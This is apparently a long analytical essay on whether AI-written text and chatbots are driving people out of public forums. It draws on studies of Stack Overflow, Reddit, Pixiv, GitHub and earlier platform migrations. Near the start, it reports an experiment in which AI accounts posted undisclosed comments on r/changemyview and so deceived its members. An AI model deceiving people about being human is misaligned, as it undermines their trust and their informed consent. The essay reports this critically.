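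People were angry because someone had deceived and experimented on them, and the lemons argument does not explain that anger very well. MacGregor said the community gets tens of thousands of comments a day. Even at 10,000 a day, the AI accounts wrote fewer than one comment in 700, far too few to make reading a waste of time, and the members who gave deltas to the AI comments had found them better than the usual ones. A forum can therefore lose trust through deception long before noise becomes a problem, and filters that remove only bad writing will not prevent it.

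It is unknown whether the experiment led any members to leave r/changemyview. The visible reaction was people speaking up, with some 1,500 comments under the announcement. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Gilbert asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. The readers' comments below that article contain a small case of authorship spillover. One reader described a close-knit Reddit group for an old video game, saying he knew its members well and was sure they were human. Another advised him to double-check, because Reddit was "basically 95% bots at this point".

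MacGregor said that every barrier that keeps bots out of a space also makes it harder for people to get in. He feared that meeting in person might become the only way to be sure of talking to a human, which Maggie Appleton had predicted in 2023.

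## Are people leaving because of AI-written text, or for other reasons?

Most of the decline that researchers have measured seems to have causes other than AI-written text, although the lemons model explains how such text could empty a forum. The best evidence is for substitution, in which people ask a chatbot instead of a forum. There is also fairly good evidence that people contribute less when they get less in return, either because AI developers use their work or because fewer people respond to it. The evidence that AI-written text itself drives people out is weaker, and consists of a correlation, a before-and-after comparison and some testimony. The evidence is weaker still for the fear of leaving a permanent record, and weakest for a general fatigue with being online. This ranking is by strength of evidence, so a cause that is hard to measure could still be large.

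### Stack Overflow's decline

Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and only 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT cannot have caused all of that decline, because nearly half of it happened before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Pang and colleagues report 108,563 questions for that month.

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences to estimate how much a new technology adds to an existing decline. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day before a chatbot appears and 60 afterwards. Over the same period, a similar forum whose members can't use the chatbot drops from 100 posts to 80. Judging by the second forum, the first would have had roughly 80 posts without the chatbot. It had 60, so the chatbot reduced posting by about 25 percent. This estimate assumes that posting on the two forums would otherwise have changed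 at the same rate. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether it did so before the chatbot appeared.

The best-known estimate for Stack Overflow comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). It compares weekly questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023 with posts on four other sites. Two were a Chinese programming site and the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in China and Russia. The other two were mathematics sites, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow was 15 percent lower on average over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and about 25 percent lower by the end of that period.

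Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway, so the true effect was probably larger than estimated. The team could not extend the comparison much further because better models soon affected the comparison sites too, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later collapse is due to AI. But weekly posts on Stack Overflow, which had been falling by about 7,000 a year, fell by about 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release.

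### Fewer questions, or too many bad answers?

ChatGPT gave people another place to ask questions and a quick way to write answers, and the 25 percent figure includes both effects. Bad answers were a problem at first. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) recounts that Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers five days after ChatGPT's release. The site's moderators said these answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them.

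Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in the votes that new posts received, although the average post should have got worse if bad answers were the main reason for the decline. The most committed members also didn't leave first, as Hirschman's argument implies they would. Posting fell by about 15 percent among people who had already written more than 100 posts, and by about 22 percent among those who had written between one and 100. Votes are a crude measure of quality, though, because moderators delete some bad answers and readers can be fooled by bad answers that are fluent. Liu cites a test in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to accepted human ones about a third of the time, although the AI answers were often wrong.

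The kinds of question that disappeared fit better with people using chatbots as a substitute. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions made up a third of the total before ChatGPT and less than 7 percent three years later. The share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Presumably people had begun asking chatbots their easy questions.

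But the number of advanced questions can fall steeply even as their share grows, if the total shrinks enough. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that the site received 3,862 questions in December 2025. If the shares for Python hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month before ChatGPT to about 2,000. By then, either chatbots were answering most of the hard questions too, or programmers no longer expected anyone on Stack Overflow to answer them.

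Han and colleagues also argue that easy questions declined mainly on topics with plenty of chatbot training text, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points on common topics and 0.11 on rare ones. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but rare topics had far fewer questions, so the second estimate is less precise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that posting fell more for the programming languages with the most public code.

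Users also describe turning to AI instead of online communities. Eight of the 11 people Pang and colleagues interviewed said they turn to AI first for quick or factual questions. One interviewee, a moderator, said AI "makes finding things faster but makes communities quieter". People in the survey reported asking, answering and commenting less since they began using AI, with the biggest drop in commenting.

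Evidence from Reddit also makes it harder to blame AI-written text. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated how many visits Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT by combining traffic from other popular websites whose traffic had previously moved closely with Stack Overflow's. Actual visits were about 12 percent lower than this estimate, a difference of roughly a million people a day. Stack Overflow also received fewer questions, but posts to Reddit communities on the same programming topics showed no detectable fall up to March 2023, when the data end. Ibrahim and Zaki, whose data run to November 2025, found no decline in requests for informational help on Reddit either.

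Stack Overflow banned AI answers within a week of ChatGPT's release and still lost most of its questions. Reddit left AI rules to each community's moderators, few of whom had written one by late 2024, and its programming communities stayed active. Burtch and colleagues think this is because Reddit's programmers have stronger social ties, which a chatbot can't replace. They took that difference from earlier research rather than measuring it, so something else about Reddit may have protected these communities.

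### When AI sends people to a forum

AI can also bring people to a forum. Google's AI Overviews, short machine-written summaries above the search results, link to the pages they draw on. They sometimes cite Reddit threads, but Google does not let them cite Reddit's adult communities. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used this rule to compare 70,683 ordinary communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025.

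After Google expanded the summaries to six more countries in August 2024, the average ordinary community rose from 105.4 comments a day to 114.5, while the average adult community fell from 32.3 to 28.8. The difference-in-differences estimate adds the first group's gain to the second group's loss, giving 12.6 extra comments a day, or 12.0 percent. The number of commenters rose by a similar proportion, so most of the increase came from additional people commenting.

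More than a quarter of that estimate comes from the decline of the adult communities. That part counts as an effect of AI Overviews only if ordinary communities would otherwise also have lost 3.4 comments a day, which is debatable for groups so unlike each other. The result is also rather fragile. In the paper's own test, it stops being statistically significant if the two groups drifted apart for other reasons by more than about 30 percent of their largest divergence before August 2024. The direction of the effect is plausible, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

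The gain was larger where people share opinions and experiences (about 17.6 comments a day) than where they mostly exchange facts (7.7). Someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may read a summary and then want the whole discussion, but a summary is often enough for someone looking up a fact. Zhang and colleagues cite another study in which AI Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia by about 15 percent.

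In August 2025 Google released AI Mode worldwide, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The extra gain in comments for experience-based communities then disappeared. AI search still increased comments in both kinds of community, but the shared gain fell from 7.7 comments a day to about 4.8. The study found no clear effect on new posts at any stage. The change after AI Mode suggests that chatbots can replace some conversation as well as factual lookups once people can talk to them on the search page.

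### Writers who get less in return

The clearest evidence for the claim that people stop contributing when AI developers use their work predates ChatGPT. In the summer of 2020, the photo-sharing site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images for commercial AI use. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* that the affected photographers left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professional and successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs.

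AI-made pictures were not yet common on photo sites in 2020, so they can't explain these departures. That makes Unsplash a useful test of whether scraping alone drives people away. It is less clear how far the result applies to forums, because a photographer may lose sales to a model trained on her pictures, while someone who explains how to fix a dishwasher usually has nothing to sell.

Forum writers can resent a platform for selling their posts and still keep using it. One person interviewed by Pang and colleagues had contributed to Reddit and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, for 11 years. He felt betrayed that the platforms had sold what he wrote, and said, "It feels like the platform profits while we do the hard work," but he was still using them seven times a week.

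For most forum writers the reward is attention, and an experiment shows that even a little of it can make them more likely to answer other people's questions. In *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022. An upvote is a vote of approval that also makes a question more visible. The experiment covered 22,856 people, each with one question. Within four weeks, 18.4 percent of those who got an upvote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3 percent of those who didn't, a relative increase of 12.9 percent. A second upvote added nothing to the effect, which was still significant after 12 weeks.

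Much of the effect on answering seems to have come from the visibility, which made other users more likely to answer the question. People who had received help were then more willing to give it. If this also works in reverse, substitution can reinforce itself. When people take their questions to a chatbot, fewer readers are left to vote and reply, and those who used to answer have less reason to. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why experienced members cut back more on answers than on questions.

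This supports one step of the lemons argument, that careful writers give up when fewer people respond. But readers might leave because a chatbot answers their questions, even if the forum has no AI-written posts.

### Sites where AI-written work did increase

A direct test would follow contributors who saw a lot of AI-written text and check whether they left sooner than others. The closest to such a test is Liu's study of 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", up to March 2024. These words became about 29 percent more common, relative to ordinary words of similar frequency, on the third of sites whose members had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, but didn't increase on the most heavily edited third.

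The number of answers also fell more on the lightly edited sites, and roughly halved on the typical one. That would fit with AI-written answers driving people out, but also with people asking chatbots instead. The sites with the sharpest rise in AI-typical words include small technical forums, such as those for the shopping software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero, where people bring specific problems that a chatbot might well solve. The same sites could therefore have had more AI-written answers and lost more questions to chatbots, without one causing the other.

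There is also no sign that regulars in particular were leaving the lightly edited sites, since the share of answers written by newcomers changed no more there than elsewhere. Liu could not observe who used a model and did not set out to explain the fall in answers.

Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share illustrations, had a much more visible influx of AI images. Its October 2022 policy allowed them but required artists to label them, and let viewers filter them out. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, Wei and Tyson (2024) analyzed 15.2 million artworks from January 2022 to January 2024. Weekly uploads had risen by about half by May 2023, while the number of comments stayed level.

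From January to April 2023, 66,463 new artists who posted only human work joined Pixiv, 4.1 percent fewer than the 69,326 who joined in the same months of 2022. (The paper gives 4.3 percent, apparently because it divides by the later number.) Established artists were as active as before. Some human artists left in protest against what they saw as abuse of AI, and uploads of human work fell for a time. In May 2023, after complaints from human artists, Pixiv banned AI images that imitated a particular artist's style and excluded AI work from its subscription service. The number of new artists recovered after these stricter rules.

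The 4 percent fall is weak evidence because, without a comparison site, it could be due to other changes between the two years. The fall is also small considering how many AI images arrived. But Pixiv's viewers could tell which images were AI-made and hide them, which readers of a text forum usually can't do with AI text, so losses might be greater on text forums. The artists who left in protest seem to have been angrier about imitation and income than about the effort of finding human work. Their departure, like that of the Unsplash photographers, may therefore be evidence about the effect of lost reward.

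### The fear of a permanent record

People are also posting less on social media, where they mostly aren't answering technical questions. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 adults in autumn 2025 and found that 49 percent of British adults who use social media actively post, share or comment, down from 61 percent in 2024 (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). Ofcom changed its method between the two surveys and calls the trend "indicative", so the true fall could be smaller or larger than 12 points.

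The reasons come mostly from a separate study in which Ofcom regularly interviews about 20 people at home. Some had stopped posting altogether. Others had become more careful about what they left online and preferred disappearing posts, such as Instagram Stories, to permanent ones. The larger survey showed similar caution, with 49 percent of adults worried that their posts could cause them problems later, up from 43 percent a year earlier. Ofcom does not list AI-written posts among the reasons.

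Fatigue is harder to establish as a cause. Two-thirds of online adults told Ofcom that they sometimes spend too long on their devices, and some interviewees had set time limits or deleted apps. Only 59 percent thought the benefits of being online outweighed the risks, down from 72 percent. All of this might make people post less, even if they still read for hours, but nobody has shown that the people who feel this way are the ones who stopped posting.

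Neither motive explains Stack Overflow's decline very well. Its questions are about code and seldom embarrassing, and gradual weariness would not have caused such a sudden drop after November 2022. Fear of a permanent record could matter much more on a forum about illness or debt.

### Where do they go?

None of these studies measures where people go after they leave an open forum, whether that is Discord, WhatsApp, a newsletter or nowhere. People who have left are hard to study. When Pang and colleagues looked for interviewees, some declined because they were no longer active in online communities.

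Someone who stops posting in public may be writing less, or may be writing just as much to a private group. Only the second would support the dark forest story, in which people move to enclaves. Ofcom's finding about disappearing posts doesn't show which is happening, because a post can be temporary and still be public. Typing a question into a chatbot is private writing too, but no other person sees the question or can correct the answer.

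The best evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and comment on one another's work. *Coding Alone* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers there from 2019 to 2025. After AI coding tools became widely available in 2022, the average number of times a programmer saved code changes rose from 89 to 119 a quarter. But comments on other people's projects fell from 4.8 to 3.2 a quarter, and reviews of other people's code fell from 6.3 to 4.7. Comments that asked a question declined more than first contacts with strangers, which is consistent with programmers taking their questions to chatbots, since chatbots can't introduce them to other people.

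Jiang did not measure private channels such as Slack and Discord, and says some discussion may have moved there. A survey of 237 of the programmers suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In it, 58 percent said they had asked other developers for help less often since they began using AI tools, and the question was not limited to asking in public. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so the share may not be typical. One respondent, who used to message colleagues on Slack with quick questions about unfamiliar software, wrote "now I just ask Claude", which means the chatbot had replaced conversation in an enclave.

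## What happened when online communities moved before?

Researchers have followed several earlier migrations from one site to another. In most of these cases, the majority of users stayed, and those who left usually chose another site that anyone could read. The main exception is technical discussion, much of which moved to chat services such as Slack and Discord, though for reasons that had little to do with junk posts.

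### Newcomers and spam

Usenet, which began in 1980, was a collection of discussion groups that universities and companies copied between their servers. Every September, new students arrived and irritated the regulars until the students learned the customs. From 1993, commercial providers began connecting their customers, and newcomers arrived all year round, which regulars called the September that never ended. Large-scale spam followed in April 1994, when two Arizona lawyers advertised their immigration services in thousands of groups.

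Spam on Usenet is a fairly close parallel to a forum filling up with AI posts, but it did not empty Usenet quickly. Traffic kept growing for years, and much of the discussion eventually moved to web forums, which were easier to use and just as open. Most accounts of the decline are recollections, and they can't separate the effect of spam from the attraction of the web. *Moving Across Lands* (Fiesler and Dym, 2020) surveyed 1,886 long-standing members of online fan communities. One respondent compared Usenet's decline to a shopping mall slowly going out of business, where every shop that closes gives customers less reason to come back.

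A company called Deja News started saving Usenet posts in 1995, and Google bought the collection in 2001. Google stopped adding new posts in 2024, but people can still search the old ones.

Email had a far worse spam problem, but few people stopped using it. By the late 2000s, security companies estimated that more than four in five messages were spam. Filters became good enough to hide most of it, so anyone can still email a stranger.

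One early kind of spam filter compared how often words appear in spam and in ordinary mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a phrase appears in one spam message in 50 but only one ordinary message in 5,000. A message with that phrase is 100 times as likely to be spam as not. If it contains a second phrase that is ten times as common in spam, and the two phrases occur independently, the odds rise to 1,000 to one.

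Later spam filters relied more on who was sending. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes notices when one server sends the same message to a million of them, and can block that server. A small provider sees too little mail to do this well. This is one reason a few companies, chiefly Google and Microsoft, now handle much of the world's email and in effect decide whose messages arrive. Messages from people who run their own mail servers often land in spam folders.

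Email therefore shows that a flood of junk doesn't always drive people into enclaves. But unlike forum users, email users could hardly leave, because they needed an address for work, banking and shopping. Their messages were also private from the start, so there was no public record to lose.

### Why unhappy members stay

People visit a forum mostly for the other people there, so it becomes more valuable to each member as more people use it. Economists call this a network effect, and it can keep a group on a site that every member dislikes.

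Suppose 100 people use a forum, and a new site would be 50% better with the same number of people. If x of them have moved, staying is worth about 100 − x to each person and moving is worth 1.5x. Moving is better only when 1.5x is more than 100 − x, so more than 40 people must have already moved. All 100 would be better off on the new site, but the first 40 lose by moving early. One fan told Fiesler and Dym that her friends refused to move until their whole network did, which she called a "game of static chicken".

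The fans in this study write stories and make art based on existing books, films and series. In the 2000s many of them used LiveJournal, a blogging site that deleted a large number of journals without notice in 2007. Most of the respondents who had left LiveJournal gave its policies as a reason. But their use of it did not fall noticeably until 2010 or 2011, by which time they had other sites to use. They talked on Tumblr, another blogging site, and posted their stories on Archive of Our Own, which fans had built and opened to the public in 2009.

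Of more than 1,500 survey respondents who had ever used Archive of Our Own, only three had stopped. The survey probably makes the whole migration look smoother than it was, because it recruited through Tumblr and Twitter and reached few people who had given up on fandom along the way.

Both destinations were open to readers. Dym and Fiesler's *Generations, migrations, and the future of fandom's private spaces* describes how fandom became more public as it changed platforms, which made older fans who valued privacy uncomfortable. Private spaces remained important alongside the public ones. *Feedback Exchange and Online Affinity* (2022) found that fan writers exchanged feedback on their work in close-knit private groups while still using open platforms to reach new people.

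### Leaving Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, changed its moderation, and renamed it X the following year. Many users said they were leaving for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose members can follow one another. Anyone can read most public posts on Mastodon.

Many journalists considered leaving Twitter, but few did. *Twitter is facing an exodus from its most devoted followers* (Ponsford, 2023) reported a survey of 2,226 journalists in which half were thinking about leaving. The Tow Center at Columbia University tracked about 4,000 journalists at 19 American news outlets up to January 2023. Fewer than ten had deactivated their accounts, and on average they tweeted 3 percent less, according to CJR's *Journalists Remain on Twitter, but Tweet Slightly Less* (2023). One reporter had set up accounts elsewhere in advance, but found that "nobody's jumping in the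 lifeboat with me".

Her experience was typical. Bin Zia, He and colleagues identified 136,009 people who had opened Mastodon accounts (*Flocking to Mastodon*, 2023). In a sample of these movers, on average only 6 percent of the people each one followed on Twitter had also moved. The median mover followed 787 accounts on Twitter, and 6 percent of that is about 47 people. Only 2.26 percent of the movers had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts within the first few weeks.

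The best retention data are for academics. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) followed scholars who had put their names on public lists of academics on Mastodon. The number posting there fell from 7,505 in November 2022 to 2,398 in October 2023, a loss of about 10 percent a month. At that rate, about half would have remained after six months. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) reported a similar result for a broader group of movers, with almost half still active after six months.

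Wang and colleagues also matched 3,131 of the scholars to their Twitter accounts. About 80 percent were still tweeting in November 2023 or later, and many of them also used Mastodon. Only 233, or 7 percent, had moved in the sense most people would mean, by staying on Mastodon for most of the year and locking or abandoning their Twitter accounts.

About 41 percent of information security researchers stayed on Mastodon for nearly the whole year, compared with a quarter of all the academics. Most of these researchers had gathered on one server devoted to their subject. A group like that can solve the coordination problem on a small scale because its members come mainly for one another. People with large followings on Twitter were more likely to leave Mastodon, presumably because they had more to rebuild.

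Bluesky, which looks and works much like Twitter, attracted academics in larger numbers. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, traced 276,431 academics on Twitter and found that 18 percent had opened Bluesky accounts by December 2024. The share was 31 percent in the arts and humanities and 13 percent in medicine. These figures count sign-ups, so they don't show how many people stayed.

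Quelle and colleagues used a court order that made X unavailable in Brazil on August 30, 2024, to test whether academics influence one another's decisions to join Bluesky. About 7 percent of the Brazilian academics joined within a month, but the order had nothing to do with most of the people in the study. The researchers compared academics outside Brazil who had several Brazilian contacts with those who had none. In a second analysis, they paired each person whose contact had just moved with a similar person whose contacts had not. The chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move and returned to normal within a week.

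One contact was often enough to draw an academic to Bluesky. This doesn't fit the earlier example, where nobody gains by moving until 40 others have. Quelle and colleagues' explanation is that joining Bluesky did not mean leaving X. By early 2025, fewer than a fifth of joiners had deleted their X accounts, and joiners were less likely to have gone quiet on X than academics who never joined. A second account takes little effort to open and is useful if others later leave X, so academics could join without coordinating.

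Bluesky also went from closed to open, the opposite of what the dark forest story predicts. A company that needs more users has a strong reason to make that change. At first Bluesky admitted only people with an invitation code, and about half of the academics who joined did so in that period. It opened to everyone in February 2024 and, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), grew from three million users to more than 25.9 million by December.

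Much of that crowd has since left. The Bluesky app had an estimated 22.1 million monthly users in late 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Similarweb data in a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. Some well-known technology writers have gone back to X. *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026) quotes their colleague M.G. Siegler, who says two of them returned rather sheepishly because they needed X for their businesses. Siegler adds that use of X hasn't really surged.

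### Reddit's blackout

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, which other programs use to read its posts. Its chief executive said the main reason was that AI developers had been training on Reddit's comments for free. The fees also made independent phone apps for Reddit too expensive to run, and the people who used them were often the site's most active members.

In June 2023, volunteer Reddit moderators protested by making their communities private, so outsiders could no longer read them. Fortune (2023) reported that nearly 9,000 communities took part and more than 4,000 were still private at the end of the first week. By late June the number was 2,503, according to Slashdot's *Thousands of Subreddits Remain Dark as Reddit Protests Approach Third Week*, so about seven in ten had reopened. Reddit had warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their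 communities closed. Moderators had more success with a similar protest in July 2015, when those of 2,278 communities persuaded the company to negotiate, according to *Going Dark* (2016).

In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) studied 9,125 people who had posted in the forums devoted to six of the independent apps. The number active on an average day fell by 22 percent between spring and autumn 2023, and they conclude that the same share of app users left Reddit for good. That estimate is probably too high, because even before the protest about six people a day in the sample stopped posting, which adds up to 12 percent of the sample over six months. Some of the others may have kept posting, but on fewer days.

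Among people who had publicly threatened to leave, daily activity fell by 45 percent, so even on a generous reading, more than half did not follow through. In the app users' ten favorite communities, the total number of people commenting each day did not measurably change.

Those who did leave had few good alternatives. Lemmy, a network of open forums modeled on Reddit, grew from 1,385 active users in June to 68,947 in July, then lost more than half of them. Reddit, by comparison, had 73 million users a day. Some moderators took their communities to Discord, but the paper includes no count of how many members followed.

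### From forums to chat servers

The move to Slack and Discord most resembles the dark forest story, but it has the least data. Since the 1990s, programmers had helped one another on mailing lists, web forums and IRC, a simple system of live chat channels that anyone could join. After Slack launched in 2013 and Discord in 2015, many software projects and hobby groups started using them. Both worked well on phones, displayed images and let members read messages they had missed.

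Convenience seems to have been the main reason for the move, and few people thought of it as leaving the public web. It even improved record-keeping for people used to IRC, which saves nothing itself, so a conversation was lost unless somebody kept a log. But people used to forums lost a lasting public record, because search engines don't list the messages and Slack's free plan hides them after 90 days.

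It is hard to say how much discussion moved this way. When Fiesler and Dym asked fans in early 2018 which other platforms they used, only 41 of 1,886 wrote in Discord. The true number was probably higher, since Discord was not a listed option, and Discord has grown a lot since.

A fast and nearly complete move also happened on IRC. In May 2021 the volunteers who ran Freenode, the main IRC network for open-source software, fell out with its new owner, resigned and founded Libera Chat, which was as open as the old network. Many projects followed within weeks. Each project's leaders could announce a new address, the software was the same, and there was no archive or list of followers to leave behind.

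### Comparing the moves

| Move | Main cause | Who went or stayed | New place | Old record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet to web forums and mailing lists, from the mid-1990s | Newcomers, spam and the arrival of the web | Slow decline, no good count | Mostly open | Google's archive |
| Email (no move) | Spam | Nearly everyone stayed | Open to strangers, with a few large providers | Always private |
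| LiveJournal to Tumblr and Archive of Our Own, 2007 to about 2012 | Deleted journals and policy changes | Little change for three years, then a steady fall | Open to readers | Mostly still online |
| IRC and forums to Slack and Discord, from 2013 | Convenience | No good count | Closed to search engines, often to readers | Depends on who maintains the old forum |
| Academics from Twitter to Mastodon, 2022–23 | New owner | A third still posting after 11 months; 80% still on Twitter | Open | On X, except for locked or deleted accounts |
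| Academics from Twitter to Bluesky, 2023–24 | New owner and politics | 18% signed up, and most kept their old accounts | By invitation, then open | On X, except for locked or deleted accounts |
| Reddit to Lemmy and Discord, 2023 | Access fees | 22% fall in activity among app users, none overall | Mostly open | Readable again once communities reopened |

The table probably understates how often people end up in enclaves, because it covers famous migrations, and researchers rarely write about a small forum whose members drift into a group chat. Still, the cases with counts consistently show that network effects strongly discourage people from leaving. They also suggest that surveys about leaving are a poor guide to what people do, which is a reason for caution when people say AI posts will make them quit.

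Small groups with strong ties move best, but groups that move together may not stay together. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) mapped communities on Twitter and Mastodon and found that American digital activists largely re-formed as a group, while American scientists and professors scattered across several groups. In MediaWell's *Social Media Stampedes* (2025), the media scholar Margaret Ng says that research teams and activist groups often migrate together, while people lose touch with casual followers. Those casual contacts matter for public knowledge because the stranger who corrects an answer about a dishwasher is usually one of them.

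Old posts have survived more often than the complaints suggest. Only a fifth of the LiveJournal users in the fan survey deleted their accounts. Total losses happen when a host shuts down. Yahoo closed GeoCities, its free web page host, in 2009, and many fan archives disappeared with it. Voat, an open imitation of Reddit that took in members of communities Reddit had banned, closed at the end of 2020. Its posts survive partly because researchers had copied them and published the dataset with *I Can't Keep It Up* (2022).

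In the fan survey, more respondents said they had lost track of people during a migration (1,518) than mentioned disappearing content (1,141). An old post may still be online after its author leaves, but nobody updates it.

### Where AI breaks the analogy

People who left Twitter needed others to move with them, but anyone can take a question to a chatbot alone. The network effects that kept people on Twitter and Reddit therefore protect a question-and-answer site much less, which may be why Stack Overflow declined so much faster than either.

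AI-written text can also spread to the new platform. People got away from Musk by leaving Twitter and from LiveJournal's owners by leaving that site, but a popular open forum will attract AI posts whoever runs it. The closest precedent is in Taiwan, where, according to Ng, Threads became popular for political discussion during the 2024 elections partly because it was free of bots. Threads is also an open platform, and the relief may not last, since spammers go where the readers are. A community would lose some members with each further move. Past movers' preference for open platforms is therefore a weaker guide to what people would do about AI posts, and a group that has already moved once because of them might well choose an enclave the second time.

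Email's defenses would also work less well against AI-generated text. Filters that look for repeated phrases depend on spammers sending the same text to millions of people, but a language model can write every message differently. Judging senders by their reputation still works, but newcomers don't have one. A forum that relied on reputation would have to distrust new members, so it would gradually become more closed to new writers.

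Finally, old posts are now worth money. Yahoo could delete GeoCities because it saw little value in millions of amateur web pages. Reddit had agreed to sell AI developers access to its posts for over $200 million across three years, as Waltenberger and colleagues note. An owner with contracts like that has good reason to preserve the archive and block crawlers from companies that don't pay. It also has less to fear from a walkout, because it can keep selling the posts that departing members leave behind.

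## Which sites and communities have closed so far, and to whom?

Most of the sites that closed in 2025 and 2026 closed only partly. Reddit plans to require a login to read much of its site. Several well-known software projects have stopped accepting code from strangers, though anyone can still read the projects' code. Hundreds of news sites block the crawler used by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages. None of these is an enclave, and only the software projects cite AI-written submissions as a main reason for closing.

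### Reddit's login wall

On October 29, 2026, Reddit said it would become a "primarily logged-in" site. People had been able to browse almost all of it without an account. According to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026), the company will start testing the change outside the United States before the end of the year and then extend it gradually. It is still deciding what people without an account can read, but the homepage will stay open, and anyone arriving from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for.

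A search for a dishwasher fault should therefore still lead to the thread about it. But the searcher may need an account to browse the repair forum's other threads, or to return later without going through Google. Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told worried users that one-off visitors from search "aren't the primary target here" (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*).

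Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, and 76.8 million of them, or 59 percent, were logged out. Logged-out users matter much less to its business than that share suggests. Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, told Fischer that engagement among logged-in users is about five times that of logged-out users. If she meant engagement per person, logged-out users account for about 22 percent of the activity on the site.

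Steve Huffman gave three reasons for the change: a better experience for users, better-targeted advertising, and protection from bots that copy posts. Advertising brought in $847 million in the quarter, nearly 95 percent of revenue, and Reddit can target ads more precisely when it knows who is reading. Everything else, including the licenses it sells to AI developers, brought in $48 million. But the licensing business depends on limiting free access to the posts, and Reddit says most unauthorized copying happens on pages that logged-out visitors can see.

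Reddit had less to lose by requiring a login once its search traffic fell. For ten years its open archive had drawn visitors from search engines, which gave the company a good commercial reason to keep it open. In the third quarter that traffic was "down meaningfully", and the company warned that its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if the trend continued. Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) attributes the decline to AI summaries of Reddit's posts. In 2024, by contrast, Google's summaries seem to have brought Reddit extra commenters.

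AI-written posts are not among the reasons for Reddit's planned login wall, which would do little to stop them. People already need an account to comment or vote, so the plan changes only who can read, and spammers with many accounts could keep posting. Reddit markets its posts as human. Wong called the site "a collection of human experiences and preferences", and the company expects such posts to become more valuable as people check what chatbots tell them.

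The plan may not stop scraping either. If visitors from search engines can still see any page, a scraper can presumably pose as such a visitor, although it would be easier to catch if it requested millions of pages.

Gach (2026), in *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse*, writes that Reddit will start switching over all its users in 2027, whereas Fischer gives no date for what follows the tests. On November 11, Marketplace still described the login requirement as upcoming. Reddit's shares fell by more than a quarter in after-hours trading, though the same results also showed weaker American user growth than investors had expected.

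Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who moderates AskHistorians, said in that program that the wall was likely to discourage future contributions. Many people read a forum for months before they write anything, and some of them will not register just to read. Huffman instead expects readers who have to register to take part more, and he plans to track how many do. The tests could show who is right if Reddit counts new writers as well as new accounts and publishes the result.

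### Code from strangers

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, where a stranger can propose a change by opening a "pull request". The maintainers, who are often volunteers, check the change and decide whether to accept it. During 2026 several projects stopped or limited pull requests from strangers.

In January tldraw, a company that makes drawing software, said it would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. Its founder explains why in *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026). At first the AI-written submissions looked good and passed the automatic tests, and the team accepted some. Then he noticed that the contributors ignored the instructions, abandoned large changes halfway, and had sent dozens of other pull requests to dozens of other projects.

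Some of the submissions were fixes for bugs that did not exist, and Ruiz traced these to his own AI script, which turned his hasty notes into neat, detailed bug reports but sometimes misidentified the problem. Outsiders gave the reports to their own AI tools, which wrote code to fix the nonexistent bugs. Before AI, Ruiz's notes were visibly careless, so nobody spent long on them.

Ruiz doesn't object to AI-written code and expects his team to use AI tools. He argues that once code takes little effort to write, a stranger's code is hardly worth reviewing. He still wants outsiders to contribute bug reports, discussion and a different view of the problem.

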